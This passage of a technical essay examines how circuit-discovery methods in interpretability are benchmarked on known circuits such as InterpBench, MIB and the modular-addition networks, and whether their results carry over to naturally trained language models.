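Its faithfulness test is demanding, because the circuit must match the network for every $x$ from 0 to 1. The last value alone passes, but so does the first, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=x$ in this range. The first would fail if the test included negative inputs. The paper uses the network to show a different problem, with searches that remove one node at a time. Removing any one of the three values changes the output, so such a search keeps all three, even though one is enough.

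Checking every swap takes a lot of computation. The XOR network has four possible inputs and therefore 16 pairs of base and source. A task with a vocabulary of ten tokens and sequences of length five has 100,000 inputs, which makes ten billion pairs to check for each component. Researchers have to test a sample, and two circuits that agree on the sample may differ on other pairs.

Functional scoring doesn't work for word grouping. Drawing a boundary around four flip-flops doesn't change any wires, so every grouping describes a chip with the same function.

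### Accepting several references

A benchmark could instead list several correct answers and score a method against the closest one. This would suit word grouping, where the publisher could accept both a single instruction register and separate fields. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly recommends that a method report all the explanations when the evidence cannot distinguish between them.

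Most of the work is in making the list. If a designer could reasonably have divided each of ten registers in two ways, there are already $2^{10}=1{,}024$ complete references. A script can generate these combinations, but someone has to decide which divisions are reasonable. For the XOR network, a complete list would have tens of thousands of entries, and for a language model nobody could produce one. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the extraction and keeping the edges that most runs select. This is practical, but it may leave out valid circuits that the extraction method rarely finds.

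A longer list of accepted circuits also makes lucky guesses more likely. A method that picks one component at random out of ten has a 10% chance of matching if the list contains only one one-component circuit. If the list contains three different one-component circuits, the chance is 30%. The benchmark would therefore have to score trivial and random results against the same list.

Preferring the simplest explanation would shorten the list, but it doesn't always leave only one. The components $A$ and $B$ in the earlier example are equally simple. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also notes that faithfulness, completeness and minimality conflict, and there may be no circuit that satisfies all three. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. A simplicity rule would be easy to apply in a benchmark, but it would use a convention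 to answer a question that the evidence leaves open.

### Judging whether a result helps

The third option is to test whether the result helps someone do a job. McKendrick and colleagues describe how DANA's developers looked for 256-bit registers to find the boundary of an AES unit, then checked for suspicious connections that could leak data from it. Such connections can reveal a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip. An evaluation could hide Trojans in several designs and measure how often and how quickly analysts find them with and without the recovered groups. A grouping would not score lower for differing from the RTL if it still led analysts to the Trojans.

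Such a test would be expensive because it would need skilled analysts, and none could work on the same design twice without remembering it. The result would also depend on the task, since groups that help an analyst find a leak from an AES unit might not help one copy the chip's control logic.

In interpretability, people usually use explanations to predict or change what a model does. These uses are easier to test automatically, but a useful explanation can still be wrong about the mechanism. Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues argued that some interventions work by activating normally dormant pathways, and so misrepresent how the model works. Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that their explanation still allowed prediction and control. Both points can be true, since the first is about the mechanism and the second is about what someone can do with the explanation.

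A usefulness test also needs a suitable baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained simple classifiers to detect whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Classifiers on every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from those of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The classifiers' accuracy was therefore not evidence that BERT's training had produced a representation of sentiment.

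## Testing whether benchmark results carry over to naturally trained models

Researchers score methods on known circuits mainly to decide which methods to trust on models whose circuits nobody knows. A score could support any of three predictions about those models:

- A method that fails on known circuits will also fail on naturally trained models.
- A method that beats another on known circuits will also beat it on naturally trained models.
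- A method that finds 90% of a known circuit will find about 90% of a natural one.

To predict that a method will fail on a naturally trained model, researchers need evidence that the method itself caused its failure on the test model, rather than a peculiarity of that model or an error in its reference circuit. To predict how methods will rank, they need scores for the same methods on both kinds of model, preferably on the same measure. Predicting a method's accuracy requires the most evidence, because the test model has to be about as difficult as the natural one. Its circuit must take up a similar share of the network, stand out about as clearly from the other components, and have about as many backups.

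Hardware researchers can directly measure whether benchmark results carry over to larger designs, because many of those designs also have public RTL. McKendrick and colleagues used this RTL to show that DANA's average score fell on larger designs. Interpretability researchers have no comparable reference for naturally trained models. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) say they know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. The evidence on whether results carry over to these models is therefore indirect.

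### InterpBench's realism tests

For each task, Gupta and colleagues compared three kinds of transformer with the same architecture: Tracr models, models with implanted circuits, and models trained in the ordinary way. They ran ACDC on each model at a range of thresholds, replaced the activation of every node ACDC rejected with that node's mean activation, and recorded the model's accuracy. They then calculated how closely these accuracies correlated between models.

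On 11 randomly chosen tasks, the SIIT models correlated more closely with the natural models than the Tracr models did. The table gives the averages for five tasks, including models trained with plain IIT. The last column shows the distance between each model's weight distribution and the natural model's on the running-fraction task, where 0 means identical.

| Model | Correlation with natural model | Difference in weights |
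|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 0.57 | 6.87 |
| SIIT | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| IIT | 0.86 | 0.12 |

This is reasonable evidence that SIIT models are more realistic than Tracr models, but weaker evidence that they are realistic enough. Correlation doesn't depend on the level of the accuracies, so a model whose accuracy falls from 100% to 60% can correlate perfectly with one whose accuracy falls from 50% to 10%. Accuracy also tends to fall in any model as ACDC rejects more of it, so some correlation is to be expected. The weight comparison doesn't account for how the weights are arranged. Shuffling all the weights in a matrix would leave their distribution unchanged but almost certainly ruin the model.

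The test also used only one discovery method. Running EAP on the natural models too might have shown whether only the SIIT models have very small gradients.

On both measures, plain IIT models resemble the natural ones slightly more than SIIT models do. Gupta and colleagues consider these differences too small to support any substantial claim, but they suggest that the extra constraint in SIIT, which makes the labels more reliable, may also make the model less natural.

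The programs are also a selected group, because training sometimes fails to implant a circuit. Tan and colleagues tried 30 programs from TracrBench and kept the eight whose models passed their check. If circuits that are easy to implant are also easy to find, scores on these eight models will be too high.

### Comparing the ranking of methods

Mueller and colleagues scored the same ten methods, not counting the random baseline, on MIB's known-circuit model and in three language-model settings. The rank correlations below are calculated from their published tables and do not appear in the paper. A value of 1 means two rankings agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. CMD and CPR are the two faithfulness measures for the language models. The known-circuit ranking always uses edge AUROC.

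| Rankings compared | Using CMD | Using CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Known circuit and GPT-2, indirect objects | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Known circuit and Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Known circuit and Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.55 | −0.23 |
| GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | 0.47 | 0.58 |

With only ten methods, a correlation has to be about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. The first three rows therefore provide little support for the claim that rankings carry over, but they don't refute it. The last row shows that even the rankings from two language models doing the same task, scored on the same measure, correlate only moderately. On CMD, the known-circuit model's ranking correlates with Qwen-2.5's at least as strongly as GPT-2's does.

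The lack of agreement with GPT-2 depends heavily on a few methods. Exact activation patching ranks last on the known circuit and first on GPT-2. Without it, the CMD correlation rises from −0.03 to 0.35. Also leaving out the two versions of EAP that used mean or optimal ablation raises it to 0.71. Those versions were at a disadvantage on the language models because the test used counterfactual ablation. These methods were dropped after seeing the results, so the higher correlations don't prove that the rankings agree.

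A more basic difficulty is that CMD and CPR measure faithfulness, while AUROC measures recovery. If the rankings differ, the methods may perform differently on natural models, or faithfulness may be a poor guide to recovery. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) gives one reason to suspect the second explanation. A method that correctly identifies components that work against the right answer will add them to its circuit early, which lowers the circuit's faithfulness and worsens its CMD.

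GPT-2 has such components. Some heads in its hand-traced circuit for identifying indirect objects lower the score of the correct name, and O'Neill and Bui report that other discovery algorithms had struggled to find them. A method that found these heads could therefore do better on recovery but worse on CMD.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by measuring both faithfulness and recovery on the same known-circuit models. MIB's main table gives only AUROC for its known-circuit model. Tan and colleagues make the right kind of comparison by reporting edge AUROC and two behavioural measures for their held-out models.

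### Does failure on a known circuit rule a method out?

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis. They argue that a method that cannot recover accurate circuits in InterpBench's models will not give faithful results in state-of-the-art language models. The argument is plausible because the InterpBench models are small and each performs only one task.

However, exact activation patching is a counterexample, because it came last on the known circuit and first on GPT-2. If its low score came from how Mueller and colleagues ran it, that score is weak evidence about the method in general.

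Similarly, EAP did worse than every other method on InterpBench, possibly because of the small gradients. But on MIB's language models, EAP with counterfactual ablation had a CMD of 0.18 or less in all eleven settings, while random rankings scored about 0.7. A researcher who had rejected EAP because of its InterpBench results would have rejected a method that finds fairly faithful circuits in much larger models, although it is unknown whether those circuits are also correct.

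SIIT trains its models with swaps, so the models may also favour methods that use interventions. In 15 of the 16 main models, every node in the circuit has a larger published swap effect than any node outside it. Ranking nodes by that effect would therefore give a perfect node AUROC on those models. ACDC relies on real interventions, so its lead over gradient methods may partly reflect its similarity to the training procedure.

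### Natural training on a known task: modular addition

Researchers can also study small networks trained in the ordinary way on a task whose correct answers are all known. One example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 8 + 6 = 2 if there are twelve numbers. The network learns its own method of calculating the answers.

According to Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Nanda and colleagues had shown that certain networks solve this task with what is now called the Clock algorithm. It treats each number as an angle. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. If $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the inputs and $\theta_c$ is the angle of a possible answer, the network gives that answer a score proportional to

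$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$$

This is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

Zhong and colleagues found that networks with a similar structure often use a different method, which they call the Pizza algorithm. It takes the average of the two points on the clock face instead of adding their angles. The average of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock. All pairs that add up to 2 have their average somewhere on the line through 1 and 7 o'clock, so the network can work out the answer from the line. Its score for an answer is proportional to

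$$\left|\cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right|\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$$

The extra factor is the average's distance from the centre of the clock. It is 0.87 for 8 and 6, but 0 for 10 and 4, which are opposite each other. Their average is at the centre, so it lies on every line. A network can solve this problem by running another copy in which each step turns 60° instead of 30°, which puts 10 and 4 at the same point on the circle.

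Both algorithms can therefore give the right answer for every pair, so distinguishing them requires the scores, not just accuracy. A Pizza network's confidence varies with the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues found sharp transitions between the two algorithms when they varied the network's width and attention strength. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once, and some learned more complicated solutions.

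A complete description of a task is thus not enough to establish a reference for a naturally trained network. This also affects how to interpret InterpBench's realism tests, because the natural model for the running fraction may compute it quite differently from the RASP program, even if it gives the same answers.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and Pizza networks are more similar than they seem. In one Pizza network for addition modulo 59, a group of neurons has a main frequency of 15, so its pattern repeats about every 59/15 = 3.93 numbers. A neuron in this group that responds strongly to one number also responds to those about four above and below it. The group therefore narrows the answer to numbers about four apart, and groups with other spacings narrow it further. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem,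 which implies that any number from 0 to 11 can be identified from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4.

At this level of description, both kinds of network run an approximate version of the same algorithm. But they still respond differently to pairs far apart on the clock, as Zhong and colleagues found. Researchers using these networks as a benchmark would have to choose a level of description, just as hardware researchers choose between words and modules. A circuit of whole heads and MLPs would probably be too coarse, since both algorithms could use the same components.

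### Group multiplication: two accounts and a proof

Researchers have disagreed about which algorithm some networks use to combine two permutations, or rearrangements, of a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) follows one earlier team's set-up, training on a random 40% of these pairs and testing on the other 8,640. The network can do well on the test only if it has learned something general about how permutations combine.

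In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks represent each permutation as one or more matrices and multiply the matrices. If $\rho(a)$ is the matrix for permutation $a$, the score for a possible answer $c$ is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})$. This score is highest when $c$ is the correct product.

Permutations have several families of such matrices, and different networks can use different ones. The same is true of the simpler cyclic groups, where the task is modular addition. Four networks trained to add modulo 113, differing only in their random seeds, each used three or four families, with almost no overlap between networks.

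In one network for permutations of five objects, the matrix account passed an ablation test. Keeping only the parts of the output that fit the matrices reduced the loss from about $10^{-7}$ to about $10^{-11}$. Removing those parts raised it to 20.9, much worse than the 4.8 for guessing uniformly among the 120 answers. But the account explained only 59% of the variance in the output scores. For the symmetries of a 59-sided polygon, it explained between 46% and 68% in three networks, compared with at least 95% in the networks for cyclic groups. Despite the excellent ablation results, something other than the proposed algorithm was evidently contributing to the outputs.

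Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, argued instead that similar networks sort permutations into cosets, which are equal-sized sets derived from a smaller group within the full one. For example, the 24 permutations that leave object 5 in place form such a group. Its cosets divide all 120 permutations into five sets of 24, according to where they send object 5. If $b$ moves object 5 to place 2, and $a$ moves whatever is in place 2 to place 4, then their product, $b$ followed by $a$, moves object 5 to place 4. Knowing where the product sends each object is enough to identify it.

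The two accounts are hard to tell apart because they are mathematically related. A permutation can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, where each entry records whether a particular object goes to a particular place, and therefore whether the permutation belongs to a particular coset. Apart from a constant part, these matrices are equivalent to the "standard" family that Chughtai and colleagues found in their network. Their finding that the matrices explained 99.9% of the variance in the network's input weights would therefore be expected under either account.

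Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both accounts had left much of the internal structure unexplained. They proposed an account that combines the two and tested it with compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation than running the network on every input. If the explanation captures the structure of the weights, the proof can cover many inputs together, but if it leaves out something important, the proof must assume the worst case, and the guarantee becomes weak or disappears.

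The proofs supported the new account for a large fraction of the networks. Wu and colleagues then examined the networks for which they could not obtain a guarantee and found that many did not fit the account. This suggests that the test can help identify wrong explanations.

The disagreement is therefore partly settled. Where the proofs succeed, the new account has stronger support than the earlier ones, but it does not cover every network trained on the task. A proof also doesn't show that an explanation is the only possible one, since another might give an equally good guarantee. These networks are tiny, with few enough inputs to check one by one. No comparable guarantee is available for a language model's behavior on all the text it might receive.

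### Hand-traced circuits as a reference

O'Neill and Bui call the hand-traced circuits in GPT-2 "ground-truth circuits", but they are really the results of earlier investigations.

Gupta and colleagues checked the circuit for identifying indirect objects by swapping activations on 10,000 examples. The table shows how often swapping a single node's activations changed the answer. It leaves out GPT-2's first MLP, whose place in the circuit is unclear.

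| Model | Nodes | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | in circuit | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| | outside | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| InterpBench model | in circuit | 86% | 99% | 100% |
| | outside | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In InterpBench's model for the same task, nodes outside the circuit have swap effects of at most 0.1%, while nodes inside it have effects of at least 48%. Ranking nodes by swap effect would therefore give an AUROC of 1. For GPT-2, the published quartiles imply an AUROC of roughly 0.56 to 0.94 against the hand-traced circuit. The method does clearly worse on the naturally trained model, though errors in the hand-traced circuit may account for some of the gap.

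Gupta and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's circuit may be more spread out or more redundant. If several heads can do the same job, swapping any one of them will have little effect. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that we should not expect an accuracy figure from InterpBench to hold for a language model.

Hand-traced circuits are also not independent of the methods they are used to test. The people who traced them relied heavily on swapping activations and watching the output, and ACDC automates much the same procedure. If a component has a backup, a person and a program may both miss it for the same reason, and their agreement would look like success. Agreement with a method that works differently, such as O'Neill and Bui's comparison of activation codes, is somewhat stronger evidence. Even then, a low score is ambiguous, because the method may have found a different circuit that performs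 the same task. Makou and colleagues found such alternatives both for copying sequences and for matching verbs to their subjects.

O'Neill and Bui also looked at whether their method's threshold for including a head could carry over between tasks. The best threshold was about the same for identifying indirect objects and for completing a range of years. They suggest that the same value might work for any circuit, but two tasks in the same model are weak evidence for this.

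*MechRL* (2026) tests a whole discovery procedure in a similar way. It uses reinforcement learning to train a program to prune GPT-2 Small on twelve behaviours, then applies the program without further training to seven others, six of which have published circuits. Brief extra training made all seven circuits smaller and more faithful. The paper concludes that the program has learned a general pruning skill. The results support this for GPT-2 Small, but faithfulness and size don't measure whether the program has also learned to find the right components.

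### Sparse models, fine-tuned models and guessed programs

A more reliable reference might come from models that are easier to trace. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero. They then pruned these models to isolate the parts needed for simple tasks, such as closing a string in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. So few connections remain that a person can follow what each one does.

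Such circuits are probably better references than those traced in GPT-2, and the models learned their own algorithms, unlike models with implanted circuits. But researchers still have to find the circuits by pruning, which is itself a form of circuit discovery. A competing method could therefore score worse for disagreeing with the pruning method rather than for being wrong. These models are also unlike ordinary ones because most of their weights are zero, an objection that Gupta and colleagues also raise to Tracr.

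Another option is to fine-tune an ordinary language model to behave in a known way, such as answering in French whenever a prompt mentions a bridge. Researchers would then know the behaviour exactly but not the circuit, because fine-tuning might only connect components that already recognised bridges or produced French. If they trained only one layer, they would know where the change was, but the behaviour would still depend on components in other layers.

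Researchers can also guess what program a language model runs and test the guess. Mueller and colleagues do this in a separate part of MIB. For two-digit addition, their proposed program has a variable that records whether to carry a one. This variable should be 1 when the model adds 17 and 25, and 0 when it adds 30 and 47. If the researchers have found where the model stores the variable, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should make the model answer 32 instead of 42.

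Researchers found strong evidence that language models answer multiple-choice questions by working out the position of the right option and then looking up its letter. This kind of swap test can be applied to a naturally trained model of any size, and it counts against the proposed program if the model's answer after the swap differs from the program's prediction. But the program is still a hypothesis, because other programs may predict the same answers. The test can show that a method found a variable that behaves as proposed, but not how much of the model's circuit the method found.

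### How much carries over

The best argument for relying on known circuits is that many discovery methods depend on facts that hold whether a network's weights came from a compiler or from training. For example, if changing a component changes the output, the output depends on that component. A method that cannot detect such a dependence in a small network is unlikely to do so reliably in a larger one.

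At least one difference between methods also partly carries over. On InterpBench, if one task is picked at random for each method, EAP-IG has an 89% chance of scoring higher than ordinary EAP. Mueller and colleagues tested the same version of EAP-IG in eleven language-model settings. It had a higher CPR than EAP with the same ablation in seven of them and a better CMD in five, with three ties. EAP-IG was ahead more often than not, but its advantage was much smaller and less consistent than on InterpBench.

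The main argument against relying on benchmark results is that the test models leave out much of what makes language models difficult to interpret. InterpBench's models each implement only one algorithm, and their circuits stand out far more clearly than GPT-2's. A method that handles redundancy poorly, or struggles with components that serve several tasks, may therefore still score well.

This matters even more for methods trained on the benchmark. Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network on implanted circuits and used it to predict the circuits of 16 models outside its training set, with a median edge AUROC of 0.946. Removing the connections that combine information from different edges lowered the score only to 0.926, so most of the network's performance came from features of individual edges. These features include activations and gradients, both of which SIIT affects.

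The program may have learned general features of circuits, or only features that SIIT training produces. Testing it on held-out SIIT models cannot show which. Tan and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to SIIT models and recommend testing on larger, naturally trained ones.

### A sequence of tests

No single test can show that a method works on naturally trained models, but researchers can look for failures in stages. Before the second stage, they should finalize all settings on models that they exclude from the rest of the evaluation.

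| Stage | Test | Result that would count against the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find circuits in compiled models after rotating the axes of the residual stream | It ranks idle components above ones that change the output |
| 2 | Find implanted circuits with several connected components | It does no better than simple baselines |
| 3 | Repeat with the same circuits implanted in different ways | Its lead over other methods disappears |
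| 4 | Measure faithfulness and recovery on the same models | Its circuits are faithful but contain the wrong components |
| 5 | Analyse small natural networks with well-studied algorithms | It gives the same account of networks known to work differently |
| 6 | Find circuits in language models and test them on new prompts | They are no more faithful than random circuits of the same size |
| 7 | Predict the effect of new interventions in a language model | The predictions are wrong |

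The second-stage baselines should include ranking components by the effect of a single swap. This ranking already separates nearly all the circuits in InterpBench's main models, so a more complicated method has to offer something else, such as greater speed or better recovery of edges. Circuits with only one component should count for little.

The third stage tests whether a result depends on how researchers built the models. They could vary the random seed, the number of spare heads and the weight of the strictness loss. They could also include plain IIT models, after checking which components outside the circuit affect the output. If EAP did well only in models with larger gradients, researchers would know that its low rank on InterpBench was partly due to the training, and that they should measure gradients in a language model before choosing a method.

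A method that fails the fourth stage could still be useful to someone who only wants a smaller network that does the same task, since they may not mind which components it uses. But its high faithfulness on a language model could not be taken as evidence of correct recovery. If faithfulness and recovery disagreed for most methods, researchers would have to stop using faithfulness as a substitute for recovery at all.

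The fifth stage can use modular addition networks from both sides of the transition between the Clock and Pizza algorithms. Only methods that describe what components compute should have to tell these networks apart. A method that returns a list of heads could pass all the earlier stages without showing which algorithm a network uses. Group multiplication is harder to use, but networks for which Wu and colleagues obtained strong guarantees are better candidates than those that did not fit their account.

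The sixth stage should include variants of the task as well as more prompts of the same form. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests 136 pairs of task variants by finding a circuit on one variant and measuring its faithfulness on the other. With circuits limited to 5% of the edges, seven pairs failed in both directions. Such a failure may mean that the method found the wrong circuit or that the model handles the variants differently. Repeating the search on each variant and swapping activations between them can help distinguish these explanations.

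*CircuitKIT* (2026) already provides software for this stage. Its library includes thirteen discovery methods, six ways of checking the resulting circuits, and matched baselines. Using the same code for every method should remove some accidental differences between evaluations.

In the last stage, researchers should write down their predictions before running the interventions. In the model trained to answer in French, a method might identify three heads that pass on the information that a prompt mentions a bridge. Disabling them should stop the model from switching to French when a bridge is mentioned, but the model should still answer in French when asked to. If mentioning a bridge still causes the switch, the method has missed another route for that information. If the model can no longer write French at all, the method has probably found the components that produce French instead of those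 that detect the trigger.
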